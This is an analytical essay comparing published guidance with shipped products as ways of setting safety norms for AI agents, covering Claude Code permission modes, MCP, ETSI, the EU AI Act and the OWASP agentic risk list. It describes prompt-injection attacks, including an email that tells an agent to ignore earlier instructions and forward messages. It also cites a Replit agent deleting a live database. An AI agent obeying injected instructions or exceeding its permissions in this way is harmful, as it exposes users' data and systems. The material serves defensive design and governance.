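# Setting safety norms for AI agents: published guidance compared with shipped products

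## What agent safety norms are and how they get set

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and tools to reach a goal, instead of following a fixed script. Agents write and run code, manage files, fill in forms and send messages on a user's behalf. Agent safety norms are the practices that agent developers expect of one another and mostly follow, whether or not they are written down. Examples include having the agent ask before it deletes a file and confining it to a single folder. The industry is still settling most of these practices. Companies try to shape them by selling agents that behave in a certain way or by publishing principles, while standards bodies and governments write their own rules.

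Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, has used all of these routes. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic calls its decision to develop a technology it considers potentially dangerous "a calculated bet".

### The parts of an agent

A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In an April 2026 post, Anthropic divides an agent into four parts, using the example of an employee who wants to file the receipts from a business trip.

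In an agent that files expense claims, the model reads each receipt and decides what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, permissions and limits. It might tell the model to flag any charge above a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim until the employee confirms it. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the company's expense system. Without them, it could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines the files, websites and systems it can reach, so the same agent can do more damage on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

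Developers can put a safeguard in any part of an agent. They can train the model to pause when an instruction is ambiguous. They can program the harness to show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. They can restrict the tools, many of which now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic created for linking models to tools and data. Or they can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Developers often combine permission prompts with sandboxes, because a prompt controls whether an action happens and a sandbox limits what it can affect.

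### Why acting without approval changes the risk

Harm from a chatbot usually requires a person to act on its answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, contrasts a user who deploys malicious code that a chatbot wrote with an agent that hacks a website by itself. A chatbot's user can check its answer before acting on it, though users are sometimes careless. An agent that acts without step-by-step approval removes that check.

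Misunderstanding and prompt injection matter more when an AI system can act as well as answer. An agent asked to "organize my files" may delete what it classes as duplicates and rebuild the whole folder structure, where a chatbot would only have produced a bad list of suggestions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides malicious instructions in content that the agent reads. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The attacker gets the messages if the agent can send mail, but only a strange summary if all it can do is summarise the inbox. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks and monitors for them, but it does not guarantee that these defences will work.

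Asking for approval at every step would restore the checkpoint, but a single task can involve dozens of actions, and an agent that stops at each one loses most of the independence that makes it useful. Users also start to ignore repeated prompts. Developers who agree that people should stay in control therefore still disagree about how often an agent should stop and for what.

### Stated, built in, enforced

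Some norms exist only as habit. At the end of 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues, three command-line agents asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents stopped only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Developers seem to have reached this convention product by product. One exception was Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, which carried on by itself once the user had set it a task.

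Written norms differ in their force. Guidance consists of published principles or advice that nobody has to follow. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early example from OpenAI, offered a set of practices as "building blocks" for best practices that the industry might later agree on, and listed questions to settle before anyone codified them. A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has agreed and published. A de facto standard is a convention that prevails because widely used products follow it, with no need for a standards body. MCP quickly became one, and 20 of the 30 agents in the Index supported it. A default is the setting a product uses unless the user changes it. Defaults are a strong way to put a norm into practice, since many people never change the settings.

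To judge a norm's influence, it helps to ask whether it is merely stated, built into products, or enforced. A norm is stated once someone publishes it, built in when products follow it without the user having to ask, and enforced only when someone other than the developer can detect and penalize breaches. These are easily confused, because a company with good published principles tends to get credit for safe products. The Index lists a safety framework for 15 of its 30 agents. Yet when Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, they found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The frameworks may have shaped those products anyway, but outsiders have little way to tell.

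### One rule in four forms

The form a norm takes matters a great deal. For example, the simple rule "ask a person before changing files" guards against both misunderstanding and prompt injection, and versions of it appear in a company's published framework, a product's settings, technical standards and European law.

#### A sentence in a published framework

Anthropic wrote in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, published in August 2025, that Claude Code "must ask for human approval before taking any actions that modify code or systems". Only Anthropic can change that sentence, and it said in the same document that it planned to revise the framework over time. Anyone with Claude Code can check the claim against the product, which makes it easier to police than most published principles. Outsiders can't check a promise about training or internal testing by trying the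 product. A breach carries no penalty beyond criticism and perhaps some loss of trust, and Anthropic wrote only that it aimed to adhere to its principles.

#### A default in a coding agent

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several permission modes in Claude Code. In Manual mode, the program asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews proposed actions and decides in the user's place. New sessions used to start in Manual mode but now start in auto mode, a change Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

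Several parties can change this form of the rule. Anthropic can change it for nearly everyone by releasing a new version, and can also switch auto mode off remotely. A company's administrator can forbid auto mode for all staff. Organisations that have applied the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. An individual user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, or skip nearly all the checks with a command-line option whose name begins with "dangerously".

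A user who turns the prompts off breaks no promise, and neither does a vendor who changes the setting and says so. A breach would be a fault in which the program edited files in Manual mode without asking. The user would notice if they looked at their files, and the vendor would have to fix the fault, face some embarrassment and possibly lose a customer. So the default is the form of norm that most directly determines what happens on a user's computer, and also the easiest to reverse.

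#### A clause in a standard

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification covers tool use in general, including changes to files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call, and that applications "SHOULD" show confirmation prompts. In specifications of this kind, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and "MUST" marks a requirement. The document uses "MUST" for matters such as the format of certain header names, and requires some clients to reject any tool that gets them wrong. For the approval of actions it uses "SHOULD", and adds that the protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user.

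Anthropic no longer owns this text, having given MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Changes go through the project's proposal process and its maintainers, as Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes. Breaches of the safety advice are hard to detect. When an agent calls a tool, the server receives the tool's name, its arguments and some details of the client program, but none of the required fields records whether a person approved the call. A client that garbles the message format will fail to connect, but one that never consults its user will work with every server, so following the safety advice depends on developers' goodwill.

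The nearest formal equivalent is a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the standards body ETSI. Under the standard, developers and operators "should" build in capabilities for human oversight. Where they rely on oversight to control a risk, they "shall" design, verify and maintain technical measures to make it work. ETSI reserves "shall" for requirements, so these measures are mandatory only when human oversight has been chosen as a safeguard. The oversight provisions do not mention files or prompts.

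This ETSI standard takes longer to change than a protocol. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reported that national standards bodies approved it. The approval procedure ran from September to December 2025, and the bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Customers and assessors are the most likely to notice a breach, and ETSI has written a separate document on conformance testing for assessors. An organisation that follows the standard has to carry out due diligence on its outside suppliers and should check that they follow it too. A supplier that falls short could lose a contract. The standard is voluntary unless a law or an agreement makes it binding.

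#### A legal duty

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the human oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act, as amended. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

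Most of this concerns the power to step in. The Act comes closest to "ask first" in its rule for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The whole article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would not normally include a coding agent on a programmer's laptop.

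Legislators can amend the oversight duty but companies cannot, and legislators have already done so once. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale, look for breaches. Under Article 85, reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, an online copy of part of the Act, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them. A provider that fails in its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. That is far more than it costs to breach any other form of norm. But nobody can yet be fined for breaching the oversight duty, because it does not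 apply until 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### Building, selling and acceleration

More binding rules are less specific. Anthropic's framework and Claude Code's settings deal with file edits, MCP deals with tool calls, and ETSI and the AI Act deal with oversight in general. This is sensible, because a standard has to fit many products and a law has to cover systems that nobody has designed yet. But it usually leaves whoever builds the harness to decide what counts as effective oversight when an agent is about to overwrite a file.

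Does influencing practice require building the tools, and if so, does it also require selling them? An organization can build tools without selling them. For example, a developer can build an agent for its own staff, or a research institute can build one to test safeguards and publish the results. Anthropic built MCP and gave it away, although it also sells products that use it.

Each route may also cause acceleration, meaning that capable agents arrive or spread sooner than they otherwise would. A popular coding agent brings its maker's safeguards to many users, but it also puts agents in the hands of people who might not have used one for another year. An open protocol gives every agent that adopts it more tools to act with. Standards and laws could slow adoption, or speed it up by reassuring cautious buyers. A developer that believes the technology may be dangerous has to weigh any acceleration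 it causes against whatever influence it gains.

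## The case for setting norms by shipping agent products

Supporters of shipping argue that a company can change what other companies build by selling a good agent with good safeguards. Anthropic's leaders are the best-known defenders of this view, though the company began with a different argument for building powerful models.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's earlier argument, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), was that safety researchers need large models to study, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Renting another company's model through a programming interface would not be enough, because researchers have to control a model to retrain it or examine its inner workings. Anthropic also wanted an organisation that could put new safety research into real systems quickly. The company acknowledged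 that safety-minded work might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Anthropic did not describe products as a way of setting norms anywhere in the document. In *Anthropic*, his published notes on it, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the document left out how the company's actions would affect other labs. He also found no explanation of how Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would resist what he expected to be enormous incentives to accelerate.

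Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called the effect on other labs a "race to the top", which he explained in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). In his account, a company adopts a responsible practice and stays competitive, and customers, the public and prospective employees come to prefer that company. Rivals then adopt the practice too, some because they admire it and others because "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor". The first company loses its advantage and has to find another good practice to compete on. Amodei said it did not matter which company won, provided they all copied one another's good practices.

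By 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on leading. In Emily Chang's Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that the value of being the "preeminent company" lay in being able to pull the rest of the industry along. He argued that if most companies behave well, the others look bad until they follow, and that some copy Anthropic while attacking it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his October 2026 public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, in which he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is ...".

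Yet his favourite examples are research and published documents, not agents or other products. He said Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had no commercial use for three or four years, and rivals set up interpretability teams anyway. He also cites the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published policy tying safeguards to how dangerous its models become, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which he compares to the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. If research programmes and documents spread this way, a race to the top doesn't require anyone to sell an agent. A case for selling one has to show what the product adds, and it might add something in five ways.

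### Defaults that users keep

Suppose a vendor sets its agent to ask before it sends an email. Most users never change the setting, so they get used to being asked and notice when another vendor's agent sends mail without asking. Some employers then require the same of any agent their staff use. By that point the setting has become a norm, even if other vendors never approved of it.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* that the company is setting "minimum safety standards just by what we're putting into the economy". Businesses build daily work around a product that behaves in a certain way, and they judge other products against it. Some of Claude's settings could set expectations in this way. Anthropic's April 2026 post describes letting users mark each action as always allowed, blocked or subject to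 approval, so that Claude might read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. People who have sorted actions that way may look for the same choice in other products.

This assumes that the agent has many users, that they leave the setting alone and that the setting is a good one. Inertia preserves a bad default just as well. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the habit that had kept people approving each edit began to keep them in a mode where a classifier decides. That is an improvement only if the classifier catches more problems than a tired user would. It is least certain that one product's default will become a norm across the industry, since someone who switches to an agent that asks less often may simply like being asked less.

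### Rivals copying a successful design

Competitors study a successful product, guess which features attracted customers, and build their own versions. A safeguard can spread this way if buyers want it or if it comes bundled with something they want.

Claude Code's Plan Mode shows how a safeguard might catch on. Users review the whole plan before the agent starts, instead of answering a series of approval prompts. They can edit or approve the plan and still step in while the agent works. This keeps users in control and saves them time, so competitors have a commercial reason to copy it, whereas a safeguard that only takes up users' time has to spread by reputation alone.

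Copying therefore works best for safeguards that improve the product or at least don't get in the way. Amodei believes there are enough of these to matter, but he has also described one that pushed competitors in the opposite direction. Anthropic blocks dangerous biology requests so strictly that biologists joke about it, and rivals sometimes use this to win customers, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on Amodei's reply to Calvin. A biology filter inconveniences the buyer and benefits the public, so a rival gains by leaving it out.

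Even when rivals adopt similar practices, the first company to use them may not be the cause. In *Two Anthropics*, Philipp Dubach treats Anthropic's founding thesis as dependent on the idea that competing on safety would lead rivals to improve their own practices. A later version of the essay points out that shared pressure from regulators could also explain why several labs have similar safety frameworks. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) gives Anthropic more credit in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, rejecting its overall plan but concluding that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

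### Developers building on a shared protocol

A company can also publish a shared protocol, as Anthropic did with MCP. Developers adopt it because one connector then works with many agents. Whoever writes the protocol can include security rules that apply to every application that follows it.

Anthropic wrote that one reason it created MCP is that open protocols let security be "designed into the infrastructure once, rather than patched together one deployment at a time". It added that open protocols keep companies competing on the quality and safety of their agents, not on who controls the connections.

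This is a good argument for building a protocol but a much weaker one for selling an agent. The security gain comes from many developers using the same rules, and it would be just as large if the protocol's author sold nothing. Selling agents even gives a company a motive to keep its protocol private, so that customers who have built connectors find it hard to leave. Anthropic resisted that motive and gave MCP to a foundation, and MCP's rules would remain in place if Anthropic stopped selling Claude Code.

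A popular agent probably helps a new protocol get started. Developers have little reason to write connectors for a protocol that no agent supports, and a company with a widely used agent can supply the first users. That advantage fades as other agents adopt the protocol.

The mechanism assumes that a protocol can enforce the safeguard. A protocol can enforce safeguards that the software at either end can check, but not human approval, which MCP only recommends. A shared protocol also spreads its design mistakes to everyone who uses it.

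### Evidence from use at scale

Some failures are too rare to show up in testing. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing this. If a million people each give the agent one task, it will happen about ten times. The company can then study those cases, change its safeguards and release a new version, and others can learn from the result.

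Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people" (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Company researchers and government institutes can test a model before release, but they cannot prove that it will never behave in a certain way, as engineers can prove for some ordinary software. Anthropic therefore monitors how people use each model for early signs of what a later one might do.

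Shipping an agent product can set safety norms only if the company notices the failures, interprets them correctly and tells other developers what it learned. The failures must also be mild enough for users to bear, because users meet them first. Exposing users to failures in this way is reasonable when the harm is a lost folder, which its owner may be able to restore, but not when nobody can undo the harm.

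Anthropic's initial release of Claude Mythos suggests that a company can learn a good deal about what a powerful model can do from a limited number of users. Until June 2026, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. Mythos found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and thousands more inside private companies, Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that month. But a rule about when an agent should ask for approval depends on how ordinary people respond to it, and a few security specialists can't show that.

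### Standing with customers and governments

Businesses that depend on an agent have reason to listen to the company that makes it. Amodei told Bloomberg that enterprise customers care a great deal about trust and long-term relationships, which he thinks makes selling to them compatible with Anthropic's values. A Fortune profile of Anthropic has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". A trusted vendor can advise customers on which permissions to grant an agent and where to run it, as Anthropic does. A large customer may then demand the same precautions from its other suppliers.

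Governments listen for somewhat different reasons. A leading company has technical staff and data that officials lack, and it can ask for rules that would bind its rivals as well as itself. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a California AI transparency law, and argued for a stronger version than the state adopted. CA23 lists the idea that commercial success helps a company influence policy among the arguments in Anthropic's favour.

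Amodei used that standing to ask for much more in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that a few years earlier nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so detailed laws might have missed them. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary policies. A fixed list of requirements, he writes, could easily direct 95% of the compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents.

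Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He adds that stricter measures may become necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

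Amodei welcomes other companies' move toward positions Anthropic had held for years, though his essay does not use the phrase "race to the top". He attributes policymakers' new openness to visible evidence of danger, early signs of AI's economic effects and a public backlash. His main example of the danger is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release until that same month. So a company may gain a hearing by building a frontier model and showing officials what it can do, before selling it widely. Product revenue still matters indirectly, since it pays for the models.

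The mechanism also depends on a company using its standing for safety. A leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI bill drew heavy criticism in October 2026 because it would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a similar existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

### Objections and replies

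A company that sells agents earns more by releasing them sooner, and a belief in the race to the top can make releasing them quickly feel like a duty. Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning, describes this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He writes that employees who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that decisions that might lose it the lead needed a very strong justification. He says the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

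Amodei replies by listing sacrifices Anthropic has made. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He told Calvin that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said in the Bloomberg interview that cutting off access in China had cost several hundred million dollars. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot through these decisions, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

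The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will hold back a model it considers dangerous. It is weaker evidence about agents, where the commercial pressure falls on many small decisions, such as how often to interrupt the user. None of these looks like a choice between safety and profit at the time, but together they determine how much control the user keeps.

Another objection is that companies competing on safety will focus on what customers can see. Daniela Amodei's argument assumes that buyers compare products and reject the one with the lower safety score. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verified the companies' own tests. Buyers therefore had no reliable score for one of the main risks of agents. They can see whether an agent invents facts, because they suffer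 the consequences, so competition should work best there.

Amodei answered part of this in 2024, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a practice should appeal to people in substance as well as appearance, and that researchers are sophisticated enough to tell the difference. This is plausible for researchers choosing where to work, since they can question future colleagues. But their choices put less pressure on rivals if the people best able to judge lose confidence in the pioneer, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the AI safety movement that helped create it. Better public benchmarks would help customers more directly, and a standards body could run them without selling anything.

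This kind of influence may also last only as long as the company leads. Amodei mostly accepts this, saying that the race to the top works far better from the frontier. His 2024 claim that it does not matter who wins looks incomplete now, because a company's example carries much weight only while the company keeps winning. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it most needs one. According to Constantin, Anthropic has said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

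How much this matters depends on how the product sets the norm. A protocol that belongs to a foundation can last even if its inventor falls behind, and a practice that rivals have adopted may continue out of habit or because customers now expect it. Default settings are much more fragile. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic has never relied on customers finding it hard to switch, so if a better agent appears, many users may move to it and adopt its defaults.

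Some critics say that the argument is a cover for commercial interest. Fortune (2025) quoted an Nvidia spokesperson who accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture" and said that this was not a race to the top. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it sells AI chips and Amodei wants tighter controls on exporting them. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, instead argues that Anthropic's sincere belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Either charge is a reason to check the company's claims, especially when it proposes laws that would also bind its competitors. But a safeguard can work whatever the company's motives. For example, an agent that asks before deleting a folder makes accidental deletion less likely, even if the vendor added that step to increase sales.

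### What each mechanism needs

In the table, a product is an agent that many people use, whether or not they pay for it. A tool is software that a developer can build and share without running an agent for the public. Copying and standing each have two rows because only part of each depends on a product.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults that users keep | A product | A setting affects only the people who run the agent |
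| Rivals copying a design | A product | Competitors imitate what they see customers choose |
| Rivals copying a published practice | Neither | Research programmes and policies can spread without an agent for sale |
| Developers building on a shared protocol | A tool | The rules are in the protocol, though a popular agent helps to launch it |
| Evidence from use at scale | A product, possibly someone else's | Rare failures appear only with heavy use, but the operator can share the data |
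| Standing with customers | A product | Buyers listen to suppliers they depend on |
| Standing with governments | Neither | Expertise and a convincing demonstration can be enough, though revenue helps |

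## The case for publishing guidance

A developer can also try to shape how others build agents by publishing guidance on good practice. This costs far less than building and selling an agent, and the writer need not be a company. Even Dario Amodei's favourite examples of a race to the top are research programmes and published policies. The most important documents for agents are statements of principle, engineering advice and a list of security risks.

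### Principles

OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, when it still described GPT-4 as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. The paper opens with a hypothetical in which a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have kept purchasing authority, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent, so each can blame the others. OpenAI proposed that society agree in advance on what a careful developer, deployer and user should do, so that people can see who fell short after an accident.

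OpenAI proposed seven practices. Developers and users should check that an agent suits its task, limit what it can do and require approval for important actions, and give it cautious defaults. They should also let users see its actions and reasoning, have a second AI system monitor it, make it traceable to a responsible person, and keep the ability to switch it off. OpenAI listed open questions after each practice, such as how to stop approvals from becoming a "rubber stamp". It did not cover attackers hijacking an agent, though it expected this to become a significant challenge.

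Anthropic covered some of the same ground in its August 2025 framework, which it hoped would "help establish emerging standards". The framework has five principles:

- **Human control.** An agent that handles expenses may notice that a company pays for too many software subscriptions, but it should get approval before cancelling any.
- **Transparency.** An agent asked to reduce customer churn might puzzle its user by contacting the facilities team about office layouts. It should explain that customers leave more often when their sales representative works in a noisy open-plan area.
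- **Alignment with user expectations.** The agent should do what the user meant. Anthropic admits that it lacks reliable measures of this, and says that control and transparency matter more until it has them.
- **Privacy.** An agent that learns of a confidential decision while helping one department should not mention it while helping another.
- **Security.** The agent should resist prompt injection and attacks through the tools it uses.

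In its April 2026 follow-up, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic shows how human control, alignment and security affected decisions about its products. Besides permission settings and Plan Mode, it describes putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. On complex tasks, Claude checks in with users about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic offers this as a sign that the training works, but the comparison doesn't include a model without that training.

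The post also describes a problem that Anthropic has not solved. Its agents increasingly hand parts of a task to subagents, which are other copies of Claude working in parallel, so a user can no longer follow the work as one sequence of actions. Anthropic asks other developers to publish evidence about how people use their agents, as it has done.

### Engineering advice

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, is a different kind of document. Its writers, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, drew on Anthropic's work with dozens of teams and explained mostly what works, not what is safe. They distinguish agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. Most of the guide concerns five patterns for workflows:

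- Prompt chaining passes the output of one model call to the next, for example from an outline to a finished document.
- Routing sorts requests and sends each to a specialised process, so that refund requests and technical questions go to different places.
- Parallelization splits a task into parts that run at once, or runs the same task several times and compares the answers.
- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, one model breaks up a task and delegates the pieces to others.
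- In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model drafts, another criticises the draft, and the two repeat this in a loop.

"Building Effective Agents", a guide published by Anthropic, mainly advises developers to use the simplest design that does the job, which may be a single model call, and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. It also gives detailed tips on designing tools. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with file paths that depended on its current folder. The mistakes stopped after Anthropic changed the tool to accept only full paths.

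Schluntz and Zhang give safety only a few lines. They recommend testing agents in a sandbox with suitable guardrails, setting a maximum number of steps, and having people review code. They do not discuss prompt injection or say which actions should need approval. Their advice on simplicity also reduces risk, though they do not stress this. A team that follows it may build a workflow with fixed steps, which has fewer ways to surprise its user than an agent does. Security specialists gave similar advice a year later for a different reason.

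### A list of risks

Those specialists belong to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open-source community that publishes guidance on AI security and does not sell agents. It published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors and listed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute among the organizations represented on its review board.

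The table lists the ten risks. The descriptions are based on a presentation by John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on the list (Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*). The examples come from the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

| Risk | What goes wrong | Named example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot |
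| Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a legitimate tool | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with access rights it should not have | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool or component feeds the agent malicious content | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
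| Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A user approves a harmful action because the agent sounds sure of itself | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit, whose agent deleted a live database |

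Sotiropoulos and his co-writers said that these risks were not theoretical. Replit did lose data, but researchers demonstrated EchoLeak without any documented harm to customers. The examples therefore mix accidents with attacks that could have happened.

OWASP also recommends precautions such as narrow limits on each tool, sandboxing and approval for individual actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights OWASP's principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Anthropic's engineers had recommended simple designs largely because agents cost more and run more slowly. Developers could therefore end up building the same modest system whether they care only about cost or only about security.

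### Shared vocabulary

Buyers and developers can't compare safeguards unless they use the same words for them. In *Building effective agents*, the developer Simon Willison complained that people who talk about "agents" tend to assume everyone shares their definition, and praised Schluntz and Zhang for defining the term and sticking to it. Anthropic (2026) cited their guide, which it had published fifteen months earlier, when it explained agents to NIST in March, but said the term still had no settled definition. It added that this was in some ways healthy because the field was still experimenting.

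OWASP's terms seem to have spread further. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports of agent failures, attacks and vulnerabilities, and gives at least one OWASP code to each of the 451 within the list's scope. Researchers can now look up reported cases of memory poisoning, for example, without guessing which words each report used. The codes are less useful for counting, because some were assigned by fixed rules and the categories overlap. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the totals as a measure of how common each risk is.

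Some agent failures still lack a name. Anthropic's submission to NIST describes an agent told to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only that person's recent emails, but the agent deletes everything from the past month and everything that person ever sent. Nobody attacks or misuses the agent, and it stays within its permissions. Anthropic argued that NIST's frameworks had no category for this, because they were based on the assumption that harm comes from either an outside attacker or a malicious user.

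A gap like that can carry over into testing. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that an attacker triggers the failure in every one. Their own catalogue lists 92 safety failures that involve no attacker. InjecAgent's designers set out to test prompt injection, so the omission is not a fault, but a developer who relied on it alone would miss the email problem. A published term for such failures would make them easier to ask about and test for, and someone could publish one without having a product to sell.

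### Checklists for buyers and auditors

A company buying an agent can't see how the vendor trained the model, but it can ask the vendor questions. A standard list of risks, such as the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, makes the answers easier to compare. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on software that screens agents for dangerous behaviour, reports that the software's risk categories cover six of OWASP's ten. A buyer then knows that supply chain attacks, communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents need another defence. Auditors can use the list too, and FINOS includes it in an AI governance framework for the finance industry.

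Ticking off a risk on a list does not show that a defence against it works. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes OWASP's lists as accessible and testable, but also as hard to translate into specific controls and thin on how attacks unfold. Two vendors could both claim to address tool misuse even if one strictly limits every tool and the other only adds a warning to the model's instructions.

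Companies that sell agents also write guides for buyers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* contains a checklist for security teams, and Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* is an eBook with examples from customers such as Coinbase and Thomson Reuters. Both require readers to fill in a form, so they probably also serve as sales material. The advice may still be good, but a vendor has little reason to include a question its own product would fail.

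OWASP avoids that conflict but has commercial ties. In September, OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors, including F5 and WitnessAI, and an expanded directory of AI security products. Companies that sell security products benefit when buyers worry about agents, so OWASP's sponsors have little incentive to play down risks, though they may emphasise those that customers can address by buying something.

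### Text that regulators can borrow

Officials who write rules for a new technology often start from what practitioners have already written. In January 2026, NIST asked for best practices and case studies on agent security to inform its voluntary guidelines, and Anthropic submitted one of the responses in March. A company or institute that has already worked out its position can respond to such a request in weeks.

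Advisory text has entered a formal standard at least once. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI cyber security, and says it is now part of the ETSI standard on AI security. Because he wrote it for a government department, the case is better evidence that an expert can influence a standard than that an independent document can.

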